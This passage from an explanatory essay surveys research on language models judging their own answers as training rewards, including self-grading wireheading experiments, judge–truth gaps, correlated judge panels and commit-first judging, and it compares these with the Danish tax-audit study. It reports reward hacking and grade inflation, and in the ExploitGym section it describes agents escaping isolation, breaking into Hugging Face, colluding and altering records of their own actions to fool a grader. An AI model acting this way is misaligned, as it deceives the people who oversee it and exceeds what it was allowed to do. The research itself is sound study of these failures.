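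*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a more recent experiment, found that a judge without an answer key trained a model about as well as the answer key did on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The judge used the same base model as the policy, and the experiment compared it with other rewards over 100 steps of GRPO. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the judge and to 76.9% with the answer key, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.75 to 1.50 points. Random rewards produced 72.8%, so training alone does not explain the gain. On problems from the AIME, a harder competition, the judge did better than the answer key on the 2024 set (16.5% against 14.4%) and worse on the 2025 set (10.8% against 13.1%).

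But 100 steps may be too few for training to expose the judge's weaknesses. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* found that prolonged training on self-generated rewards led to reward hacking and a sudden, complete collapse in performance. The self-evaluation experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* also collapsed, after matching the performance of training on correct answers.

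### Grading against experts' criteria

A model can grade its own answers with more guidance when experts have spelled out what a good answer contains. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 conversations from HealthBench, a physician-annotated medical test from OpenAI. Each conversation has its own criteria, 11 on average. The model judged separately whether its answer met each criterion, and its reward was the points it earned divided by the total positive points available.

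This experiment compared a frozen judge with one that changed along with the policy. The table gives scores on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations that Ye and colleagues kept out of training. GPT-4.1 was the final grader.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with a frozen copy as judge | 0.446 |
| Trained with itself as judge, usual sampling randomness | 0.486 |
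| Trained with itself as judge, more randomness | 0.500 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 0.462 |

The changing judge gave better results, and its agreement with physicians did not deteriorate during training, even though the model was a lenient grader from the start. Before training, it gave its own answers 0.288 on HealthBench Hard, nearly twice the 0.147 that GPT-4.1 gave them. Grading with many narrow questions probably leaves less room for exploitable errors than giving one overall grade. However, the answers became longer and less clear.

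The main outside contribution was the criteria. When Ye and colleagues replaced the HealthBench data with synthetic data, the model improved less. The final test also used the same kind of criteria as the training data, so it mainly shows that the model became better at meeting such criteria. *Grad2Reward* (2026) found that, on medical and scientific questions, letting a model with 1.5 billion parameters judge itself was almost as useful as using a much larger judge.

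### When self-improvement has to stop

In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) asked how long a model can keep improving from its own rewards. They trained a model to judge another model's answers against a list of criteria. For each criterion, the judge explains its reasoning and writes YES or NO. A copy of the judge then checks this judgment, and the copy's score is the only reward. After every training step, the copy receives the judge's new weights.

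In their first design, the checker also replied YES or NO to a list of questions, and the reward was the share of YES replies. This created a shortcut. Liu and colleagues describe the checker's score as

*S* = *aU* + *bB* + ε,

where *U* is the true quality of the reasoning, *B* is the tendency to write YES and ε is random error. Training that made the judge more likely to write YES also made the checker more likely to do so, because the two shared their weights. The reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, while accuracy improved by only 0.1 percentage points. Liu and colleagues then had the checker give a single score from 0 to 4. With this change, the reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy by 6.3 points. They don't claim to have closed every shortcut. They also had to block judgments that contained a forged score in the checker's format.

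To decide when to stop, they used 100 prompts for which people had verified the correct verdicts. These verdicts never entered the reward. Every ten steps, Liu and colleagues calculated

*V* = [*A* + 2(1 − *e*)] / 3,

where *A* is the judge's accuracy and *e* is the checker's average error as a share of the 0-to-4 scale. The error counts double because GRPO learns from differences between scores. If two scores are each off by *e*, the difference between them can be off by as much as 2*e*.

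For Qwen3.5-9B, *V* peaked at 0.742 near step 130. With the judge's accuracy at 73.7%, this implies that the checker was still off by about one point out of four on average. Training continued to step 200, with these results:

| Test of the judge | Before training | Near step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria on the 100 verified prompts | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria on the same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
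| HealthBench, agreement with physicians | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| RubricBench, choosing the better of two answers | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Summaries, correlation with human ratings | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |
| ProfBench, professional tasks | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |

Accuracy on the hard criteria kept rising after step 130, while every other score in the table fell. A developer who tracked only that accuracy, even with human-verified verdicts, would have trained for too long. The checker's scores were becoming less accurate, which was the warning sign. The late decline was much smaller in two other models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, so the right stopping point depends on the model.

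Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge and checker need to improve together. A frozen checker raised accuracy on the hard criteria to only 62.7%, which supports this. The comparison with a larger outside checker, Qwen3.6-27B, is less clear. It did worse on HealthBench, where accuracy fell to 79.8%, but slightly better at choosing between answers and rating summaries. Its results also changed little by the end of training, when its correlation with human ratings of summaries was 0.459, against 0.345 for the self-checking model.

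The experiment needed existing criteria and answers from 16 language models in addition to the verified prompts. But people had to verify only about 250 verdicts, far fewer than labeling the whole training set would have required. The trained judge was also useful for training other models. Qwen3.6-27B scored 80.9% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 81.5% after DPO on the trained judge's preferences. DPO on the untrained judge's preferences lowered the score to 79.0%.

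### Self-judged rewards in released models

Developers have also used self-judging in released models. According to Ye and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model with a "Self-Critique Rubric Reward" that compared pairs of answers using a limited set of rubrics. Ye and colleagues used many task-specific criteria in their own method, partly to make reward hacking harder.

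*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a more thorough use of self-grading. DeepSeek used rules and test cases for tasks that a program can easily check. For other tasks, it replaced the usual separate reward model, which needs extensive human annotation, with the model being trained, which graded its own answers using rubrics. Reinforcement learning trained the model both to write answers and to evaluate them. DeepSeek still used a small, varied set of human annotations, which presumably helped keep the grading accurate.

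DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, for fields such as mathematics and programming, and then trained one final model to imitate them. The final model could therefore inherit the benefits and the errors of the specialists' self-judging. DeepSeek calls the scoring "highly robust" but gives no error rates for the judge in its description of the method.

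## An experiment in which the model's own grade is its reward

Yuan and colleagues used a model's grades only to rank its answers, but Africa and Ting made the grade itself the reward. They tested whether language models would learn wireheading, which means interfering with how a reward is measured. The word comes from experiments published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking rewards such as food.

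Africa and Ting argue that better reward design can fix ordinary reward hacking, but that preventing wireheading requires a system in which the agent cannot control its reward. Suppose a heating controller earns a reward whenever a thermometer reads 20 degrees. If the thermometer hangs next to the radiator, the controller can earn the reward while the rest of the room stays cold, and moving the thermometer solves the problem. But if the controller can set the reading itself, moving the thermometer doesn't help, and the designer has to take away that access.

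### Why the top grade wins

Africa and Ting's proof concerns an agent that acts repeatedly. Each action earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes the sum of its future rewards, with each reward multiplied by γ for every step of delay. γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The proof assumes that one action, such as claiming the top grade, is always available and always earns 1. Honest work earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1.

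An agent that always claims the top grade collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

No strategy can beat this, because no reward is higher than 1. If the agent instead works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible, it collects at most

*r* + γ/(1 − γ).

The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − *r* − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − *r*,

which is positive whenever *r* is below 1. With *r* = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, for example, always claiming the top grade is worth 10, and one honest step followed by top grades is worth at most 9.2. The value of γ makes no difference to the result. In the language of tax evasion, nobody audits this agent's returns, so every false claim pays.

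The proof shows which strategy is best, but training may not find it. The proof also doesn't imply that the work will get worse, because the reward depends only on the grade. An excellent answer and a nonsensical one get the same reward if the model grades both 1.

### Separating overconfidence from incentive

A model may give itself high grades because training rewards them or because it overrates its work. To tell these causes apart, Africa and Ting trained models in three set-ups.

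| Set-up | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | True score |
| Honest | Yes | True score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts and differ only in whether the grade determines the reward. Any extra grade inflation in Selfgrade should therefore come from the model's control over its reward. Comparing Selfgrade with Control would not show this, because the Control model never states a grade.

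Despite its name, the Honest set-up does not reward honest grades. Training reinforces whatever grade the model wrote after its answer, whether 0.2 or 1.0, if the answer scored well, and makes that grade less likely if the answer scored badly. On average this favours no grade over another, so the grades mainly reflect the overconfidence that the model already had.

Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, so the model saw each one five times. To save computation, they trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged.

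On summaries, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Grade inflation on summaries was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest. Overconfidence can therefore account for 0.55 of Selfgrade's inflation, and control over the reward for the remaining 0.37, about two fifths of the total. Some of that 0.37 may reflect worse answers instead of higher grades, because inflation also grows when accuracy falls.

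For sentiment, by contrast, inflation was only about 0.20 in Selfgrade and close to zero or negative in Honest, so nearly all of it came from the incentive. Arithmetic also showed inflation in Selfgrade but little or none in Honest.

Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summaries because the task is ambiguous, which makes a guaranteed top grade more attractive than an uncertain honest one. A simpler possibility is that the model gave every answer full marks on every task. Its inflation would then be 1 minus its accuracy, which is 0.95 at an accuracy of 0.05 and 0.20 at an accuracy of 0.80. The same grading could therefore produce both the large figure for summaries and the small one for sentiment. Testing the role of ambiguity would require ambiguous and clear tasks on which the model scores equally well.

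Mistral inflated its grades in Selfgrade but still got 75% of the arithmetic right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward that add up. But a right answer earns no reward by itself in Selfgrade, so Mistral may just have kept an ability it already had. Once every grade is 1, training soon has almost no effect on the answers. Until then, a high grade reinforces even a bad answer, which may be how Llama's summaries came to score below those in Control.

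### How far the result goes

The figures for summaries depend on ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. If the reference is "The council approved the new bridge on Tuesday", then "Local politicians gave a river crossing the go-ahead" scores very low, although it reports nearly the same news. A decent summary can therefore have a ROUGE score of 0.20. If the model grades that summary 0.75, the measured inflation is 0.55, even though a human reader might agree with that grade. Some of the apparent overconfidence in Honest may therefore come from a mismatch between the two scales. The mismatch affects Selfgrade too, so it should largely cancel out in the difference of 0.37 between them. The sentiment and arithmetic results don't have this problem, since those answers are either right or wrong.

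The experiment's small scale limits how far its results apply to other models. Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist grade inflation or exploit their control more subtly. The short training matters less for the main result, because 500 rounds were enough for the reward to approach its maximum. It matters more for the Honest set-up, where longer training might have changed the grades.

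The experiment is also an extreme case, because the model's reward was whatever number it wrote. Developers can avoid that design, but whether this is enough depends partly on whether a capable model will look for ways to influence its grader when nobody has given it any.

### Agents that tried to influence a grader

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI spent several days trying to get around an automated grader. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. They escaped the isolation that OpenAI had set up for the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal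 research model drove most of the activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), produced for the evaluator METR and the research organization Redwood Research, examines the agents' messages and written reasoning.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from this group. Africa and Ting's proof does not apply directly, because the agents had no guaranteed way to get full marks, but a similar comparison does. If an attempt to fool the grader has a probability *q* of earning full marks, it is worth *q* on average. Honest work on an impossible task is worth zero, so an agent that cares only about its score does better by trying to fool the grader, even if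 *q* is small.

The agents soon found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flag alone would have been enough to pass.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of this work went into finding a general way past the imaginary check. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their own task was impossible. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, OpenAI first said on 21 July that the models were after the test solutions. In August OpenAI still called the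 search for solutions a primary driver, but added that many agents continued the attack because of what they believed about the grader.

Some agents tried to change the evidence that a grader would see. Wijk and colleagues studied agents' transcripts and found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% altered parts of it, although every case the researchers saw was a small trial. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts the researchers read. Both found that the attempts were mainly meant to deceive the automated grader, not people.

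Other agents tried to change the test itself. One put its own version of a test program where OpenAI's systems might have used it, which would have made the agent's task easy. OpenAI found no sign that any test used it. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert the same day, and the company then stopped the evaluation.

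None of this raised the agents' scores. By 13 July, when the investigation by Wijk and colleagues ends, the agents had not found a general way past the grader. OpenAI calls the episode a "failed metagame", meaning that the agents reasoned incorrectly about how the test would score them.

### What the agents' response to a check adds

In Africa and Ting's experiment, a model's behaviour changed only because training reinforced the grades it had written. The OpenAI agents changed their behaviour during a test, in response to a check they had only read about. They were more like the taxpayers who reported more income after a letter announced an audit, but the taxpayers became more honest, while many of the agents looked for ways to conceal what they had done.

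One reason may be that some agents thought honesty could no longer help them. They believed that seeing the flag by an unintended route was enough to disqualify them, and they called themselves "poisoned". Other agents recruited them for experiments that would likely ruin the chances of whoever ran them but might reveal something useful to the group. If an agent expects to be penalized whatever it does next, the penalty gives it no reason to stop. The agents were also willing to help each other, unlike Becker's offender, who weighs only personal gains and losses.

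Reinforcement during earlier training may have contributed to the behaviour, according to OpenAI. In its training records, OpenAI found a case in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which reinforced what it had done. Over a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, agents increasingly probed their surroundings in ways that their tasks did not allow. Wijk and colleagues could not check OpenAI's explanation because the agreed scope of their investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

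Their account is also limited because they had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on AI models, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol had played a smaller part in the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the exceptions they mark.

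The incident doesn't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards and let some agents work far longer than its products allow. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools. Some agents refused to join the attack, although over 90% of those that had already been active on the message board for at least four hours did.

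OpenAI has since paused some of its reinforcement learning and expanded its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task. These graders also reward an agent for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If stopping earns a reward of *s*, and an agent that tries to fool the grader gives up that reward, the attempt raises its expected reward only when *q*, the chance of success, is greater than *s*. With *s* at 0.3, an attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success would no longer be worth making.

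## An experiment in which a model trains against its own verdicts

Africa and Ting's model wrote its own reward. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) instead had a model judge its own answers in a separate prompt, then trained it on those verdicts to test whether its answers became more accurate or only more likely to be accepted.

In the main experiment, the small open model Qwen3-4B both wrote and judged the answers. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. It then judged every answer using the question, the working and the final result, but no reference answer. Its instructions were to grade strictly and solve the problem independently. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

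Zhou also ran a hidden check, using a program to check the model's final answers on 1,319 other GSM8K problems against the correct answers. The correct answers never appeared in a prompt or affected the reward, so training could not teach the model to satisfy the check. Similarly, a tax authority could audit a random sample of returns to estimate evasion, without fining anyone.

Over the two rounds, the share of answers that the model accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while its accuracy stayed near 0.20. Zhou also ran a control that used the correct answers instead of the model's verdicts to choose which answers to prefer. The inflation did not appear in the control, so the verdicts caused it, not DPO. But accuracy didn't improve in the control either, so the flat accuracy in the main experiment doesn't show that the verdicts prevented learning.

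### The judge–truth gap

The judge–truth gap is the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are right. It is the grade inflation of a judge that gives only two grades, accept and reject. Let *A* be the accuracy, *f* the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) and *m* the false-negative rate (the share of right answers that it rejects). The judge accepts

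*A*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *A*)*f*

of all answers. Subtracting *A* leaves

gap = (1 − *A*)*f* − *Am*.

Wrong answers that the judge accepts widen the gap, and right answers that it rejects narrow it. Of 1,000 answers from the trained model, about 200 are right and 800 are wrong. Zhou found that the model accepted right answers only about 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 940 answers in total, it must therefore accept about 198 of the right ones and 742 of the wrong ones. That makes *f* about 0.93 and *m* about 0.01, and the gap is

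0.80 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.01 ≈ 0.74.

The gap was already about 0.52 before training, so most of it came from a judge that was lenient from the start. Training added the remaining 0.22.

The gap can't exceed 1 − *A*, because *f* is at most 1 and the second term can only reduce the total. It reaches this limit when the judge accepts everything. A model that gets 95% of its answers right can't have a gap above 0.05, however badly it judges, so a small gap does not prove that the judge is good.

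Zhou repeated the experiment with four sizes of Qwen3 and measured the results on 128 of the test questions. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy after training | Share accepted | Gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.159 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 0.841 |
| 4 billion | 0.299 | 0.909 | 0.609 | 0.701 |
| 8 billion | 0.331 | 0.951 | 0.620 | 0.669 |
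| 14 billion | 0.391 | 0.922 | 0.531 | 0.609 |

The larger models were more accurate, which lowered the limit, but their gaps were closer to it than the smallest model's.

These accuracies are very low for school mathematics because Zhou switched off the models' thinking mode and made them reply in a short fixed format. When it can reason, Qwen3-4B solves more than 90% of the same problems. With normal reasoning, the gap was only about 0.09, because the judge had few wrong answers to accept. The main result therefore comes from a model that had to guess at problems it could have solved, and is weak evidence of how much a capable model would inflate its verdicts on easy work.

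Large gaps did appear without this restriction when the problems were hard enough. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs for 120 recent coding problems with its reasoning switched on, and about 70% of the valid programs were wrong. Without any training, Zhou then selected the program that the model's own judging favoured from a growing number of candidates. Going from one candidate to 16 increased the gap from 0.20 to 0.588, while the share of selected programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

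When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as both policy and judge, the share of accepted answers rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs but not in the other two. Accuracy barely changed in any of the five. Answers became much longer in the three runs where acceptance rose, which might have been a warning sign even without the hidden check.

### Why more judges did not help

Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted many of the errors that Qwen had learned to make, which suggests that Qwen was not accepting them merely out of self-preference. A panel that passed an answer only if all three judges accepted it passed 55% of the wrong answers, compared with the 47% it would have passed if the judges had erred independently. The strictest of the three accepted 57% on its own, so adding the other two made almost no difference.

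According to Zhou, this happens because all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, and training makes the wrong answers look more plausible. Suppose three judges each accept a wrong answer with probability 0.5, independently of one another. All three then accept it with probability 0.125. If the answer becomes plausible enough to raise each judge's probability to 0.95, all three accept it with probability 0.86. Zhou proves that any voting rule fails in this way as every judge's probability of accepting the wrong answer approaches 1, provided that extra votes for an answer never count against it and a unanimous vote is enough to pass it.

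Using the panel's verdict as the training reward made the problem worse. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of wrong answers that they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, also accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. A panel of evaluators also failed to prevent reward hacking in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*.

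Judges share errors even when nobody is training a model to fool them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

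*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy and other established methods of combining them, but none closed more than 11% of the gap.

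Better judges may share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 comparisons between two answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker open models to the panel made the errors more independent but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%, so independence is not worth much if the extra judges are often wrong.

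Models from other families can still be useful as checkers, and Lu and colleagues found that stronger models are better at this. But the answers in that study did not come from a policy trained to satisfy the checker. When Zhou trained the Qwen policy against a Llama judge, the gap was 0.40, smaller than with self-judging but still large.

### Answering before judging

Zhou greatly reduced the errors by making the judge answer the question itself before comparing its answer with the policy's. The judge had to write its answer in a form that a program could read, and it accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The table compares this method with other ways of judging the trained policy's answers.

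| How the answer was judged | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| By Qwen3-4B, with the original prompt | about 93% |
| By the larger Qwen3-14B | 77% |
| By Qwen3-4B, told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain | 71.9% |
| By a unanimous panel from three families | 55% |
| By Qwen3-4B, after committing to its own answer | 1.2% |
| By Qwen3-4B, after solving the problem without seeing the policy's answer | 1.0% |

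The third and fifth rows come from a subset of 128 questions. In both, the judge could see the policy's answer throughout and was told to work out its own. In the fifth, it also had to write down its result before comparing the two, and it got 97% of the questions right. Zhou concludes that the shown answer had been swaying a judge that was able to solve the problem. But the order of the steps may not explain the whole drop, because the judge also lost its discretion over the verdict. Once it had written a result, it could pass only a matching answer.

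Zhou's independence bound gives a reason to expect such a low rate. If the shown answer doesn't influence the judge's own answer, the judge can accept a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed the share of those questions it gets wrong itself. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when working independently, so it should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. The rate of 71.9% was about ten times that, which is evidence that the shown answer influenced the verdicts.

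The bound depends on how well the judge does on the questions the policy got wrong, which may be the hard ones. A judge that solves 93% of all questions but only 60% of those the policy missed could accept up to 40% of the wrong answers. Zhou's set-up made such overlap between the judge's and the policy's mistakes unlikely. The same model was right 93% of the time as a solver and 20% of the time as the policy, mainly because the policy had to answer without reasoning. If both could reason equally well, they would probably make the same mistakes more often, as models did when Jin and colleagues had them answer medical image questions a second time.

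Having the judge answer first also prevented inflation when used as a training reward. Zhou repeated the Qwen3-4B experiment, but had the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 0.65 to 0.89. Accuracy didn't improve. A similar reward, with Qwen3-4B as the solver, also prevented inflation in three runs with Gemma as the policy. In those runs, the solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra reasoning.

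### When the judge gets the answer wrong

Committing to an answer can widen the gap if the judge can't solve the problem. On the coding problems, it raised the gap from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, but lowered the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B.

A stronger judge can have the same weakness. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write short programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judge them. In each of 12 rounds, Sonnet wrote eight new programs. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from the judge, and the two highest-scoring programs became the starting point for the next round. Hidden tests measured whether the programs worked.

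One task was to merge intervals that touch or overlap. The winning program also merged the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, which don't touch. Opus found the line responsible, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. The visible tests had no case that exposed the mistake. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. When the judge first wrote its own solution, no program scored highly and then failed the hidden tests.

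On another task, which involved reading durations such as those in a timetable, the same change increased the number of highly scored failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Opus had written a program that accepted badly formed input, and the search now rewarded programs that resembled it. By the end of one run, the programs passed the same share of hidden tests as the judge's own solution, 0.667, while their average score was 0.99.

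Gozel suggests having the judge attempt the tasks beforehand and scoring its solutions on hidden tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the interval task in all three attempts, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it under ordinary judging. Opus solved the task in only one of three attempts, so its success after answering first may have been partly luck. A wrong first solution could have misdirected the whole search. With only four tasks, two of which were too easy to reveal any problem, the study shows that the problem can occur but not how often. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

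*No Free Labels* (2025) offers broader evidence for the same limit. It compared models' verdicts with human judgments of 1,200 answers, including answers to new questions about business and finance. The models agreed with people much less on questions that the models could not answer themselves. Giving a model its own answer as a reference helped only when that answer was right, while references written by people improved agreement overall.

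Few developers seem to have the judge answer first. Gozel examined the default judging set-ups in eight widely used evaluation tools and found 24 for which this would make sense, but none required it. Nine told the judge to work through the problem step by step with the answer already in view, much like the prompt that left Zhou's false-positive rate at 71.9%.

### Tasks without a single right answer

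Answering first works only when a program can check whether two answers match, as it can with numbers. Two good essays on the same subject will not match, so for open-ended work developers may hope that a judge will do better if it reasons at length before scoring.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this hope. They treated a relatively strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. Policies trained against the judges that did not reason all ended up with high rewards but low scores from gpt-oss-120b, and using larger judges delayed this without preventing it.

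Policies trained against the best reasoning judges also earned high scores from the stronger model, but when Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to deceive judges instead of doing the task. The answers also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where a policy with only 8 billion parameters beat the baseline model on creative writing about 90% of the time. Zhou's hidden check could not have failed this way because it compared final numbers instead of using a model's judgment. If the audit is itself a language model, a policy may learn to fool it without ever training against it.

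The judges' accuracy before training did little to predict how training would turn out. After learning to imitate the stronger model, the two kinds of judge agreed with it almost equally often, yet they led to very different policies. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise warns that reinforcement learning easily exploits judges of mathematics that haven't been specially trained for the task.

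Another approach is to show the judge an opponent's criticism. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which one model solved competition mathematics problems, a second argued that the solution was wrong, and a judge read both sides before deciding. When the judge saw only the solution, the rewards it gave kept rising during training, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With the critic, accuracy rose further and then levelled off. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the peak accuracy reached with the judge alone and the peak reached when rewards were based on the correct answers.

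Unlike a second vote, the critic is rewarded for finding faults that the judge might miss. But it also learned to manipulate the judge by using capital letters and claiming that flaws were catastrophic and irrefutable. Accuracy collapsed in early runs that didn't limit the length of its criticism, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton had to set a limit. That limit may also have kept the critic from explaining some real errors.

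## Tax returns in the Danish audit experiment and later field tests

In 2007 SKAT, the Danish tax authority, audited a random sample of tax returns to measure how honestly people had filed them, much as Zhou's hidden check measured the accuracy of a model's verdicts. The following year it warned some taxpayers that they might be audited, to see whether they would report more income. Kleven and colleagues published the results in a working paper in 2010 and in *Econometrica* in 2011.

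### What the Danish auditors found

The experiment covered 17,764 self-employed people and 25,020 employees, a category that included pensioners and unemployed people. SKAT randomly chose a little under half of them and set out to audit every item on the returns they filed in 2007. It gave no warning and did not tell them the audits were part of a study. These audits took up 21% of SKAT's auditing resources that year. SKAT did not audit the other taxpayers, even if their returns would normally have led to an audit.

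SKAT also had third-party reports, in which employers, banks and other institutions state what they have paid a person. Kleven and colleagues could therefore separate income that third parties had reported from income that only the taxpayer had reported. According to the working paper, third parties reported 95% of all net income. The table gives average amounts per taxpayer, weighted to represent the Danish population. A US dollar was worth about 5.2 kroner.

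| Type of income | Reported by third parties (kroner) | Evaded | Self-reported (kroner) | Evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All net income | 195,969 | 0.3% | 10,069 | 36.9% |
| Positive amounts only | 223,882 | 0.2% | 20,102 | 15.8% |
| Self-employment | 1,164 | 0.9% | 9,234 | 11.6% |
| Shares | 3,783 | 0.8% | 1,852 | 14.9% |

Overall, the auditors found evasion worth 1.8% of net income. Self-reported income made up only 5% of the total but 87% of the evasion.

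The figure of 36.9% partly reflects how net income is calculated. Subtracting deductions and losses from positive income halves the self-reported total, so the missing amount is a larger share of it. Among positive amounts alone, the auditors found 15.8% missing. But auditors find only evasion that leaves a trace, so the true rates are probably higher, especially for self-reported income. Official US estimates for 1992 therefore multiplied the evasion that auditors had found by 3.28. That number came from a survey of taxpayers in the 1970s, and Kleven and colleagues considered it too imprecise to use.

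Self-employed people hid less than 1% of the income that their clients had reported to SKAT, despite their reputation for evading tax. This suggests that the outside report matters more than the kind of person who earns the money. Evasion of third-party reported income was 0.2% where the payer had deducted tax before paying, as employers often do, and still only 2.1% where the payer had not, so these deductions probably don't fully explain the honesty. SKAT did not decide at random which income third parties would report, so other differences between types of income may explain part of the gap in evasion between income that third parties report and income that they don't.

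### How few audits can go with honest returns

SKAT normally audited 4.2% of individual returns. It rarely fined anyone, because inspectors found it hard to tell fraud from an honest mistake. If every hidden dollar were equally likely to be found, as the basic deterrence condition assumes, evasion should have been very profitable.

Kleven and colleagues drop this assumption in their version of the model, where the risk rises with the amount hidden. If *p*(*e*) is the probability of detection for someone who hides an amount *e*, hiding one more dollar changes the expected gain by

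τ[1 − (1 + θ)(*p*(*e*) + *e* · *p*′(*e*))],

where τ is the tax rate, θ is the penalty as a multiple of the evaded tax and *p*′(*e*) is the increase in the detection probability for each extra dollar. Setting this to zero gives their stopping condition, *p*(1 + θ)(1 + ε) = 1, with ε equal to *e* · *p*′(*e*)/*p*(*e*).

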